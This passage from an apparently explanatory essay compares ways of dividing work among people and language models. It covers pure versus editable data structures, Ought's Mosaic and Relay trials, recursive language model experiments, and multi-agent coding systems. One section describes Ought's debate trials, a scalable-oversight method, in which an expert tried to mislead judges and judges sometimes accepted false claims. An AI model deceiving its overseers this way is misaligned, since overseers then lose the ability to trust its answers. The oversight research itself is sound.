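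The same method improves on storing the novel as a chain of pages. A worker who corrects page 280 of a chain has to rebuild the links for 280 pages. If the pages are stored in a tree, she has to replace at most nine branching points. More branches at each point shorten the path from the top of the tree to a page. Leroy describes trees with 32 branches at each point, which reach a million items in four levels. A person or language model can easily read 32 labels at once, so the logarithmic extra work of avoiding in-place edits would be small for them.

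Part of that slowdown comes from following pointers rather than from editing. *On pointers versus addresses* (Ben-Amram and Galil, 1988) compares computers that can go straight to any numbered memory location with computers that must follow pointers. A tree lets the pointer-following computer imitate the other one in time *t* log *s*, where *t* is the number of steps and *s* is the amount of memory. Leroy explains why the logarithm is unavoidable if the data cannot be packed more tightly. When each item leads to two others, following *p* pointers in a row can reach only about 2ᵖ places, so some places in a large memory are always far away. This holds even if the program can change its data, so editable workspaces that link to one another have the same difficulty.

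To find extra work caused only by the ban on editing, Pippenger constructed a task in which a program first learns a fixed rearrangement of *s* items. It then receives batch after batch of *s* new symbols and must output each batch in the rearranged order before it sees the next.

An impure program prepares *s* empty slots and links them into two chains, one in arrival order and one in output order. For each batch, it fills the slots along the first chain and reads them along the second. A pure program cannot prepare slots, because nothing it built earlier can point to symbols that arrive later. It has to reorder each batch from scratch, and *t* yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 2ᵗ orders. A thousand items have 1000! possible orders, so it may need about 8,530 tests per batch, whereas the impure program only fills and reads a thousand slots.

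The proof needs both of Pippenger's restrictions. The program must finish each batch before it receives the next, and it can only store symbols and compare them for equality. Without the first restriction, a pure program could read many batches together and match the impure program's speed. Pippenger conjectured that editing also saves work on ordinary problems, but thought a proof was far beyond the methods of the time.

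Even in this example, the advantage disappears if the pure program may postpone work. Bird, Jones and de Moor report in *More Haste, Less Speed* that a program in a lazy language solves Pippenger's problem in linear time, as the impure program does. A lazy program avoids the obstacle in Pippenger's proof because it can build a structure around values it doesn't have yet, just as workers in Patchwork can pass on answers that don't exist yet. Filling in a missing value is a kind of edit, but each value is filled in only once, and the language does it automatically.

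Software can also hide edits from the workers. Leroy describes a method, due to Baker, that keeps the latest version of a list in ordinary editable storage and records every other version as a set of differences. Workers would see only data that never changes, and opening the latest version would take no extra work, though opening an old one takes longer.

These results all count the operations of a single sequential program that always holds the pointer to the latest version of its data. But without a shared page to edit, workers in separate branches of a tree have to pass a pointer to a corrected text up through one chain of replies and down through another chain of questions. None of the proofs measures how many of these calls editing saves, though the saving is probably a better argument for editing than the logarithmic factor.

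### Models that fall short of the ideal

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected to all proofs about optimal models. A perfectly trained model would solve problems outside P, but in practice nobody can build a machine that solves such problems at any useful size. Safety arguments for these training schemes usually describe the perfectly trained model, so they don't establish that a real one would be safe.

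Hubinger accepted that conclusions about the ideal don't automatically carry over to real models, but he didn't think this counted against the proposals. Researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. He described the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory. Another commenter compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best behaviour given unlimited data and computing power. Real systems never have either, but the commenter still trusted an algorithm more if it had started from such a proof.

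The same commenter pointed out that P is a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve a small logic puzzle even if larger versions are intractable, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, while a worker with 15 minutes has a fixed limit. Hubinger's proofs also have workers imitate a Turing machine, and no one expects them to answer a question about a novel, for example, that way.

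These replies defend the proofs as a way to compare designs, and for that purpose upper limits are more useful than proofs of what a design can compute. If contexts have a fixed maximum size and calls store no data that outlasts them, better training cannot take an answer-only tree beyond EXP. The result that strong HCH can reach R is less informative about real systems, because nobody could carry out most of the computations that are in R but not in EXP.

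The call counts matter for much smaller tasks. In principle, distillation could hide the difference between 13,859 calls and 10, since a trained model can answer a question directly instead of making more calls. But the model must be able to work out the answer by itself, and nobody knows a general way to find an arbitrary machine's state at step 1,000 without working through the 999 steps before it.

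## Trials with people: question trees and relays

The proofs about computing power assume that workers never misread questions or make other mistakes. In late 2018, Ought tried two ways of dividing work among real people. In Mosaic, the trial closest to the immutable-pointer design, participants built trees of questions and answers with pointers. In Relay, participants took turns editing one shared document. Each trial used about 50 hours of participants' time.

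Ought called both trials "exploratory experiments" and did not expect them to provide substantial evidence for or against splitting up hard thinking. It wanted to learn which software, questions and strategies would make an informative trial possible. Neither trial had a control group of people who solved the same problems alone or under another design.

### Mosaic's question trees

Over two months, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions using Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from the AI company OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

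Participants saw one workspace at a time. In every session except the last, they generally had 90 seconds to contribute to it. Mosaic counted budgets in working time instead of calls.

Ought found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, or roughly 6 to 24 times as long. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. In the second session, for example, participants worked on five questions. Even if ten people had worked for the whole hour, each question would have received only two hours of work, and they spent some of the hour on discussion. The low number of finished trees may therefore be due more to short sessions than to any limit on what question trees can do.

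Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but no session tested this. It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of splitting up thought. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, confirmed that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research background.

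### Changes after the first sessions

The 90-second limit forced people to split up questions, but it also made them frantic, and Ought concluded that the rush might make the problem harder than necessary. It came to prefer a character limit, such as 400 characters (about 70 English words) in and out of each workspace. A worker under this limit still sees only a small part of the problem but has time to think about it. The character limit also fits the theory better, because the three designs differ in what information reaches a worker, while results under a time limit also depend on how fast she reads and types.

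Ought responded to the slow progress by adding oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and all the background information. Oracles answer the subquestions that people could clearly split up if they had the time, and everyone else works on the ones where this is in doubt. In a group working on the novel about the burnt letter, for example, an oracle could list the characters on pages 1 to 30 while the others tried to work out whether the signature was genuine. This saves a lot of labour, but a tree with oracles no longer shows that ordinary workers could have finished the whole job. Oracles' answers are also probably better than those of the subtrees they replace, so the workers above them see fewer mistakes than they would in a real tree.

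In mid-2018 Ought planned to have a human manager assign tasks to about five participants. This was harder for the manager than Ought expected, so a program took over. The program kept two people from being in the same workspace at once, spread work evenly over the top-level questions and made sure people dealt with subquestions before the questions that depended on them. It followed fixed rules, unlike Hearsay-II's scheduler, which estimated which step was most promising. In the long run, Ought wanted the question-answering system to make these decisions itself by answering the question of which workspace a given user should see next.

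The participants needed conventions too. Ought at first told people to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers, but later let them do anything the software allowed. One unsettled question was whether a worker should use all the time allotted to her part of the tree or return what she could not use well. Ought's rule that a worker should return whatever most helps her caller does not settle this, because unused minutes might help a branch she cannot see. The participants collected proposed norms in a document but did not yet follow them consistently. Even a design without editing therefore needs some agreement between workers, although avoiding such agreement is supposed to be an advantage of pure calls.

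### Relay's shared document

Ben Goldhaber ran Relay from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short computer program. The site checks answers automatically. Each player had ten minutes with a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The next player, who had not yet seen any of the earlier work, then took over both. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

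In one simple puzzle, players must find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player might restate the problem and note that the number 5 has six such sums, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. A second player could write a program, and a third could check that it gives 6 for 5 before running it for 100. If it gives 7, the third player can tell that something is wrong without understanding the program.

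By December 2018, Ought had counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours. Players had solved four of the puzzles, and 25 had received at least five attempts. The final count, published in 2020, is slightly higher, at 103 volunteers and 48 hours, but the numbers of puzzles and solutions are the same. It reports 25 puzzles with relays of more than five people.

The relays solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but most puzzles received little work. Most volunteers played only a few times, and their turns were spread across the puzzles. Each puzzle got an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, and many people working alone would also need that long. Some of the unfinished relays might have succeeded with more turns.

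Several of the relays show what happened in more detail:

- **Prize Strings.** In three attempts, the players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.
- **Empty Chairs.** Seven people made significant progress on the mathematics but did not solve the puzzle.
- **A Scoop of Blancmange.** After 13 attempts, the answer was wrong only in the eighth decimal place.
- **Pandigital Step Numbers.** This was the longest relay, with 41 players and almost seven hours of work, and it failed.

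The longest relay is better evidence against the method than the overall rate, because it used several times as much labour as a person alone would have needed. The puzzle asks for numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a record of the digits it had found, and one faulty line recorded the first digit as missing. The bug survived until the last player because the problem was too complex for anyone to find it in ten minutes. Testing the program on 9876543210 might have exposed the bug. That number meets both conditions, but the program would probably have rejected it because it recorded the 9 as missing.

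The number of solved puzzles can also overstate how well people in a relay built on each other's work. According to a second-hand report from one participant, people often spent their turns catching up and repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. This experience may not be typical.

### What the players learned

The players mostly did not know one another, so they had little reason to trust the code they inherited, and Ought confirmed that earlier players did introduce bugs. Players also needed several attempts to get used to the format. Newcomers tried to advance the solution as far as they could in ten minutes, but a relay does better if each player makes a small contribution and leaves the next one in a good position. Skill varied widely, and some players could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. As a result, Ought often could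 not tell whether a relay had failed because of the hand-overs.

It seemed to help when players wrote tests for parts of the problem, kept a list that separated tasks ready for work from those that still needed to be made concrete, or spent part of a turn tidying up for the next person. In the relay on Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, a puzzle about prime numbers, the shared document became so messy that later players spent some of their turns cleaning it up and writing out the next steps. Players also began to mark notes with square brackets and strikethrough to show others what to read and what to skip.

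One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, in a few cases, needing all ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task, such as finding a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A player can do that in ten minutes without understanding the whole puzzle.

Goldhaber drew a similar lesson about software. A good tool would let players hide details, so that a successor sees only what she needs, and a player who sets a subtask should first decide what it will return. These features resemble locked pointers and calls with a defined answer. Relay began with a shared record that everyone could read in full, but its organiser came to want some of the restrictions of the other two designs.

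### Why the trials do not rank the designs

The two trials differed in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | Mosaic | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| What people shared | Questions, answers and pointers in a tree | One document and one code editor |
| Task | Mostly SAT reading questions | Project Euler puzzles |
| Time for one person alone | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 to 90 minutes |
| Limit on each turn | Usually 90 seconds | 10 minutes |
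| Participants | 7 to 10 per session, familiar with the research | About 100 volunteers of varied skill, mostly strangers to one another |
| Total labour | About 50 hours, including discussion | 47 to 48 hours |
| Problems solved | A few | 4 of 40 |

If the Mosaic groups had solved more problems than the Relay players, that might have been because their questions were easier or because they were more experienced. Neither trial covered all three designs. Nobody worked in a tree without pointers, and Relay had a single shared document, without the linked workspaces and stale marks in Ought's proposal for persistent workspaces.

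In the trials, Mosaic's participants spent most of their time dividing questions and recombining the answers, while Relay's players spent much of theirs reading what others had left and looking for mistakes in it. One would expect both from the designs, but Ought didn't measure the time spent on either separately.

Little, Chilton and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a narrower question in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*. Online workers did writing, brainstorming and transcription tasks, either alone or by taking turns improving one another's results. Taking turns raised the average quality in every task, and the gain was statistically significant in writing and brainstorming. It also reduced the variety of the responses, and a series of workers could get stuck on a version that no small change would improve. These results support letting people build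 on a shared text, at least for short tasks that one person can understand completely.

A controlled experiment in *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) is closer to Relay. Of its 28 developers, some worked on ordinary programming tasks and others on microtasks, in which a developer identifies one thing the program should do, writes a test for it and then writes the code. Microtasks shortened the time newcomers needed to get started and improved code quality and each developer's productivity. Every microtask included testing, which Relay's players had to think of themselves. But software generated the microtasks, while workers in an HCH system have to find the right way to divide a problem, which Ought's participants struggled to do.

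A fair comparison of the three designs would change only the rule for sharing. It would assign people at random from one pool, give them the same practice, and set them the same unfamiliar problems. Every worker would have the same limit on characters per turn, and every group the same total labour, with one further group of people working alone. The answers should be easy to check and hard to guess, so Project Euler problems would be more suitable than a multiple-choice exam.

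The problems should also take one person hours to solve, since the designs are meant for work that is too big for any single worker. With a question that takes one person five minutes, the trial would mainly measure the overhead of splitting it up. Longer problems require much more labour, however. If each of 20 problems takes one person two hours, and splitting the work multiplies the labour by six, testing three designs would take 720 hours, more than seven times what Ought spent on Mosaic and Relay together.

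### What became of the programme

Ought later had enough people for a trial of this size. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, so 720 hours would have taken about five weeks. But Ought had decided not to continue with Relay, and since March 2019 it had been studying how to divide the work of checking answers rather than the work of producing them.

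Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that even moderately interesting tasks needed extremely large trees. Oracles could fill in most of a tree, and the best way to choose the remaining branches was to let an opponent look for places where splitting the question fails. This is close to a contest over whether an answer is right. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Ought also saw no reason to rebuild answers piece by piece if experts or trained models could already give good ones.

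In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a text, such as what a reviewer thought of an album. One came from an honest expert and the other from an expert trying to mislead the judge. Both experts could read the whole text, but the judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest before a different judge. The trees were still too large, and in an extreme case 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. It also found that good strategies did not emerge from play, and it began having several people vote on the same step to reduce careless mistakes.

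Ought (2020) reported a simpler test with claims about film reviews. One expert supported each claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and another added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step convincing. With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, but Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under two other reported settings, four in ten of the accepted claims were false. The judges often disagreed about the same step.

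Some judges also lacked context that they could not have known to ask for. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, which seemed plausible because the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were older and that one had finished college, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. The novel's dinner scene is difficult for the same reason.

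Ought then turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that also breaks reasoning into steps. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff recalled that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. When an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method was at fault. The findings had seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use.

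In September 2022 Ought released a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to language models. A year later, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding. Most of Ought's staff moved there, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

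## Trials with language models: isolated calls and shared files

Using language models avoids several of the practical problems Ought had with people, because a program can start any number of identical workers and control exactly what each one reads. Since 2025, researchers and companies have built systems resembling each of the three designs and tried them on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to a web browser.

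Academic groups have run controlled experiments on isolated calls and on long texts that workers reach by reference. The evidence on files that many workers edit comes mainly from companies describing their own products. The companies explain failures in useful detail, but their accounts have no proper comparison group.

### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues proved theorems about idealised models that make calls and receive only answers, and they also trained real models to work this way. One task was satisfiability, deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. For example, the conditions might be that if Ann comes to a party, Ben comes too; if Ann comes, Ben stays away; and Ann or Cara comes. A worker assumes that Ann comes and makes a call to check the rest. The call returns "No", because Ben would have to both come and stay away. The worker then assumes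 that Ann stays away, and a new call returns "Yes", because Cara can come alone.

The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, to imitate this procedure on puzzles of up to 30 conditions. They tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three levels of difficulty. Puzzles at the hard level had 31 to 50 conditions, more than any puzzle in training.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
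|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to make calls | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt only | 88% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The larger models had no training on the task, so these scores cannot separate the benefit of isolated calls from the benefit of training. The small model's score on hard puzzles was also modest, at 64 out of 100. Guessing would score that high only about once in 300 attempts, so the model had learned something that carried over to longer puzzles.

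The system was an answer-only tree, except that every call received the whole puzzle along with its own subtask. All workers could therefore read the same fixed text, much as the expert in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could look up facts. This was easy to arrange because the puzzles were short.

A second experiment, on Go, was a fairer test. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of the same small network from scratch to determine whether the player to move can force a win on a 4×4 board. Each copy learned to reproduce an exact solver's search. The first wrote the whole search as a single growing text (chain of thought). The second also worked in one text but could erase finished parts and keep summaries. The third made a call for each new position and got back only "win" or "lose".

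| Measure | One growing text | One text with erasing | Isolated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, same lengths as in training | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner, backed by a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three copies gave the right final answer on more than 96% of positions of familiar length. But a model can name the right winner after a faulty search, because there are only two possible answers and the board is tiny. Isolated calls had a clearer advantage on the stricter measures. The gap was widest on long searches, though the network that made calls still failed on most of them.

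### Why seeing less can help

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, asked whether isolation changes what a model learns, apart from reducing length. Their task was arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of every result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), one call doubles 2 to get 4, another squares 4 to get 16 and keeps the 6, and the last step adds 1 to get 7. One network learned from the complete record of all the calls, while an identical network learned from the same calls but saw only one subtask at a time.

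Both networks were almost perfect on new expressions of the size seen in training, but they differed on longer ones. Training records had at most 595 tokens. On records up to a quarter longer than that, the network with isolated calls got 99.3% right and the network with the full record got 79.0%. On records one and a half to two times the training length, the scores were 99.6% and 14.2%. Guessing a digit would give about 10%. The network with isolated calls dropped to 76.4% only on records more than five times the training length, where some single subtasks were longer than any it had trained on.

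Yang and colleagues suspected that the full record contained shortcuts, meaning patterns that happen to match the right answer in training, so they planted some. In one version, a value returned by a call deep in the record always equalled the final answer during training but no longer did in the test. The network with the full record gave the planted value in 92.7% of test cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The other network, which could not see the value, was right in 87.3%. In another version, the answer could be identified during training by whether its position in the record was odd or even. The full-record network followed this pattern in 90.3% of test cases.

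Yang and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that learning favours simple rules. They proved that a network that reads the full record needs only slightly more machinery to do everything the isolated one does, so it loses almost no accuracy on familiar data. But the extra text also offers more simple rules that fit the training examples by accident. They proved that if the network learns a rule simpler than any that uses the subtask's own text, it will fail on some subtask when shown it alone, despite having solved it in training.

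This matters for distillation because a model trained on workspaces full of other workers' notes has more accidental patterns to pick up than one trained on questions alone. Here a model learns a wrong rule because its input includes too much, whereas the model in the lorry example failed because its input left out a fact.

However, each subtask's text in the experiment contains, by design, everything needed to solve it. That is true of "square 4" but not of pages 10 to 12 of the novel, where an isolated call would not see the loan that makes the dinner scene matter.

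### A long text held in a variable

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system for handling inputs too long for any one context. A program stores the input as a variable in a running Python session. The top-level model starts with only the text's length and a short sample from its beginning, and writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to subcalls. It keeps the results in other variables, which remain available until it sets a final answer.

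For the 300-page novel, the model could write a loop that sends each three-page piece to a subcall, stores the 100 replies and prints only those that mention a letter. If the replies cast doubt on the father's signature, the model could run another loop over the same pages with a new question.

Zhang and colleagues' system combines elements of all three designs. The variable works like a pointer, because the model can pass on text it has not read. Subcalls return only their answers. The Python session is an editable workspace, but only one worker uses it. In the simplest version, a subcall is a single request to a model. In deeper versions, each subcall gets its own session and can make further calls.

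The researchers tested this on four tasks. In the first, the model had to answer questions about codebases of up to 4.2 million tokens. In the second, it had to answer research questions using information scattered over 1,000 documents. In the third, it had to sort the entries of a long list into categories and combine the results. The fourth was similar but required comparing pairs of entries. GPT-5, the stronger of the two main models, could read 272,000 tokens at once, and the 1,000 documents were at least 20 times that length. Its subcalls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

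| Set-up | Codebases | 1,000 documents | Sorting entries | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, variable, no subcalls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, variable, one level of subcalls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, variable, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, variable, no subcalls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
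| Qwen3-Coder, variable, one level of subcalls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, variable, three levels | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

For GPT-5, access by reference accounts for nearly all the gain on codebases and documents, where the answer depends on a few places in a long text. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0 on the document task, higher than any version with subcalls. (An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task.) With one level of subcalls, GPT-5 cost an average of $0.99 per question on the 1,000 documents, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that Zhang and colleagues estimated it would cost to have GPT-5-mini read them all.

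Subcalls helped GPT-5 when nearly every line affected the answer. Code can find keywords but cannot judge what kind of question an entry asks, so without subcalls the models fell back on keyword rules. In the pairs task, GPT-5's score rose with every added level of subcalls, while the coding agent with a file scored only 4.8. The pairs task had only 20 questions and the sorting task 50, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between 4.8 and 76.0 is too large to be chance.

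Deeper recursion often hurt Qwen3-Coder. Its score on codebases fell from 66 without subcalls to 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues blame the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread when its subcalls also had to write code.

They also tested whether the system could split up hard reasoning when the input is short. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with the Python session and subcalls. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess problems but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Models in 2026 therefore had some of the same trouble dividing questions as Ought's participants had in 2018.

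### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

A harness is the program around a language model that decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, compared four ways of running the same model:

- The model reads everything in one context.
- A coding agent called Pi keeps the input in a file and can start subagents, which are further agents that it gives part of the work.
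- The model has the input in a variable and can write code but cannot make subcalls.
- The model has the input in a variable and can make subcalls from inside its code.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When the model read the whole input directly, it often scored best on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. When the input was in a variable and the model could make subcalls, it learned more slowly, but its score on long tasks closely followed its score on short ones. The researchers' explanation is that each call resembles those in training even when the whole task doesn't. A loop that sends 20 pieces to subcalls is almost the same program as a loop that sends 1,000.

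On some tasks, such as tracing paths through a network of points, the model could write code that did the whole job without any subcalls, even on longer inputs. It needed subcalls on tasks where each piece requires judgment. Pi had subagents too, but it learned habits such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand, and these failed on longer inputs. It therefore mattered that the model could make its calls from a program instead of wording each one separately, and not only that it could split up the work.

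In a harder test, the researchers averaged scores over eight other collections of long tasks. Before any extra training, two models showed opposite results.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one context | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Coding agent with a file and subagents | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Variable, no subcalls | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Variable and subcalls | 15.3 | 46.1 |

The weaker model did worse with each addition, while the stronger one did better. The researchers found that the weaker model worked in much the same way under every harness and the stronger one made real use of subcalls, so a sharing rule can help only if the workers know how to use it.

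Zhang and colleagues then trained the stronger model to split tasks better. They used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to analyze sample tasks and past attempts, find a good way to divide the work, and create easier tasks that the same method would solve. In three of the eight collections, the training program answered the model's subcalls with prepared replies, much as Ought's oracles filled in parts of a tree. A prepared reply can replace a real one because a subcall affects its caller only through its answer.

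After this training, the average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5. The model also took an average of 6.5 steps, down from 18.4, and made subcalls in 97.4% of its attempts, up from 43.2%. The gains probably depend partly on the researchers having designed the practice tasks with the test collections in mind. When they trained the model on general short tasks instead, the average rose only to 48.5.

The last experiment tested calls within calls. The researchers chose 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four. The model received each task only after solving the one before, with two attempts at each. At that rate, it should finish at least 90% of the chains. When it worked through all four tasks in one context, it finished 55.2%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh subcall after each solution lowered this to 47.2%. After practice at handing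 over, the model finished 77.5%.

The untrained model got worse with the same practice, falling from 19.3% to 9.9%. So a fresh context at each step helped only once the model could solve the single tasks and hand over the rest.

### Research agents that report to a leader

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts several subagents, which search the web at the same time, each in its own context. They report their findings to the lead agent, which writes the answer. According to Chiao's translation of the post, the lead agent also saves its plan to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

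Most of this system is an answer-only tree with one level of calls. The memory works like a workspace, but it is meant to preserve the lead agent's plan, and the subagents don't use it to correct one another.

According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent in Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. By Anthropic's figures, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and a single agent uses about 4 times as many, so the system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens, since Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent can't easily use that many tokens, however, because its context fills up. Subagents let the system read more text than any one context holds.

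Anthropic recommended such systems only for valuable work that divides into many parallel parts or involves more information than fits in one context window. It said that most coding tasks have fewer parallel parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

### The argument for one shared context

In the same month, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its first principle, according to *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025), is that agents should share their full context, including the complete record of their work instead of single messages. Its second is that every action carries implicit decisions, so agents that act separately may make conflicting ones.

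Yan's example, which he also discussed in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), was building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one subagent making the scenery and another the bird. Neither subagent's instructions specify the art style or how fast things move, so each subagent decides, and the parts may not fit together even if each is good. Yan compared passing work between agents to a game of telephone, in which the message loses something at every step.

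The same post described an earlier failure in coding tools. A large model explained in words how to change a file, and a small model made the change. The small model often misread the instructions because they were slightly ambiguous. Later tools mostly had one model decide on the change and make it. In HCH terms, the small model was a worker that received a slightly ambiguous question and had no access to the caller's context.

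Two differences may reconcile Yan's advice with the experiment in which a full record made a network worse. The arithmetic subtasks were self-contained, while a request to draw a bird leaves most of the important choices open. The arithmetic networks also learned shortcuts during training, whereas Yan was writing about finished models that need information to do their work. In an HCH system, following the advice means giving each worker an open pointer to everything earlier workers did. Like Ought's chain of notes, that works only while the record fits into one context.

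About ten months after the post, Cognition partly changed its view, announcing that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), only one agent writes code at a time, and others contribute without changing it. For example, one agent may review what another has written, or a small, fast model may call a larger, more expensive one for advice.

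This arrangement keeps the shared record but lets only one agent edit it. The other agents can read the code and return comments, like workers in an answer-only tree who can also read a fixed text. Having one editor prevents the conflicting changes Yan worried about, but it gives up much of the speed that parallel work could bring. Cognition's conclusions come from its own product, and its accounts contain no controlled comparison with other arrangements.

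### Cursor's shared file

Cursor, which makes a code editor, took the opposite approach and had many agents write at once, to see whether large groups of them could finish projects that take human teams months. Its January 2026 report, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin), is the most detailed account of how shared files fail.

In the first version, all agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, so that no two would claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, some crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

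Cursor then dropped the lock and let agents read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents both see that task 14 is free and one claims it, the other's claim fails and it has to reread the file. This was simpler and more reliable than the lock. Each write in effect applies to one version of the file, similar to how Patchwork's commands build on a fixed earlier workspace.

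A deeper problem was that, with nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for completing a whole feature, and work went on for long periods without progress. Hearsay-II had needed its scheduler to deal with the same problem of control. Small steps had worked better in Relay, where the players took turns on a single puzzle.

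Cursor's solution was to divide the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start further planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it and add their changes to the code without consulting one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the work more than it helped and the workers could settle conflicts themselves.

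With this arrangement, agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, in 1,000 files, in close to a week. Hundreds of workers added changes to the same copy of the code with few conflicts. In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's product to a different programming framework. The result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful human review at the time of the report.

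The planner-and-worker system passes tasks down a tree, as HCH does with calls, but puts the results in a shared record that everyone can edit instead of returning them up the tree as answers. The planners, rather than a program, choose which part of the work needs attention, a choice Ought had left open in its proposal for linked workspaces. Cursor's system lacked that proposal's stale marks, which would prompt planners to start up again when their tasks are complete. Lin noted that planners should do this so that they can plan the next step.

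Cursor's results are impressive, but they are weak evidence for comparing its approach with others. Lin did not report how far a single agent would have got with the same number of tokens, which totaled trillions across the company's experiments. He also thought the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the models or the harness, so it is hard to credit the results to the sharing rule. His later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, described a system of many thousands of agents that ran without interruption for a week and made most of the changes to the browser. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have imperfections.

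### Which tasks suited which design

| System | What workers share | Closest design | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: Go | Positions and results | Answer-only tree | Searches with a known rule for splitting | Controlled experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues: variable with subcalls | A fixed text that the caller can pass on unread | Immutable pointers, with a private workspace | Questions about very long texts | Controlled experiment |
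| Anthropic: research agents | Tasks and findings | Answer-only tree | Broad searches of the web | Company report |
| Cognition: Devin since 2026 | Code that one agent edits and others read | Editable workspace with one editor | Software | Company report |
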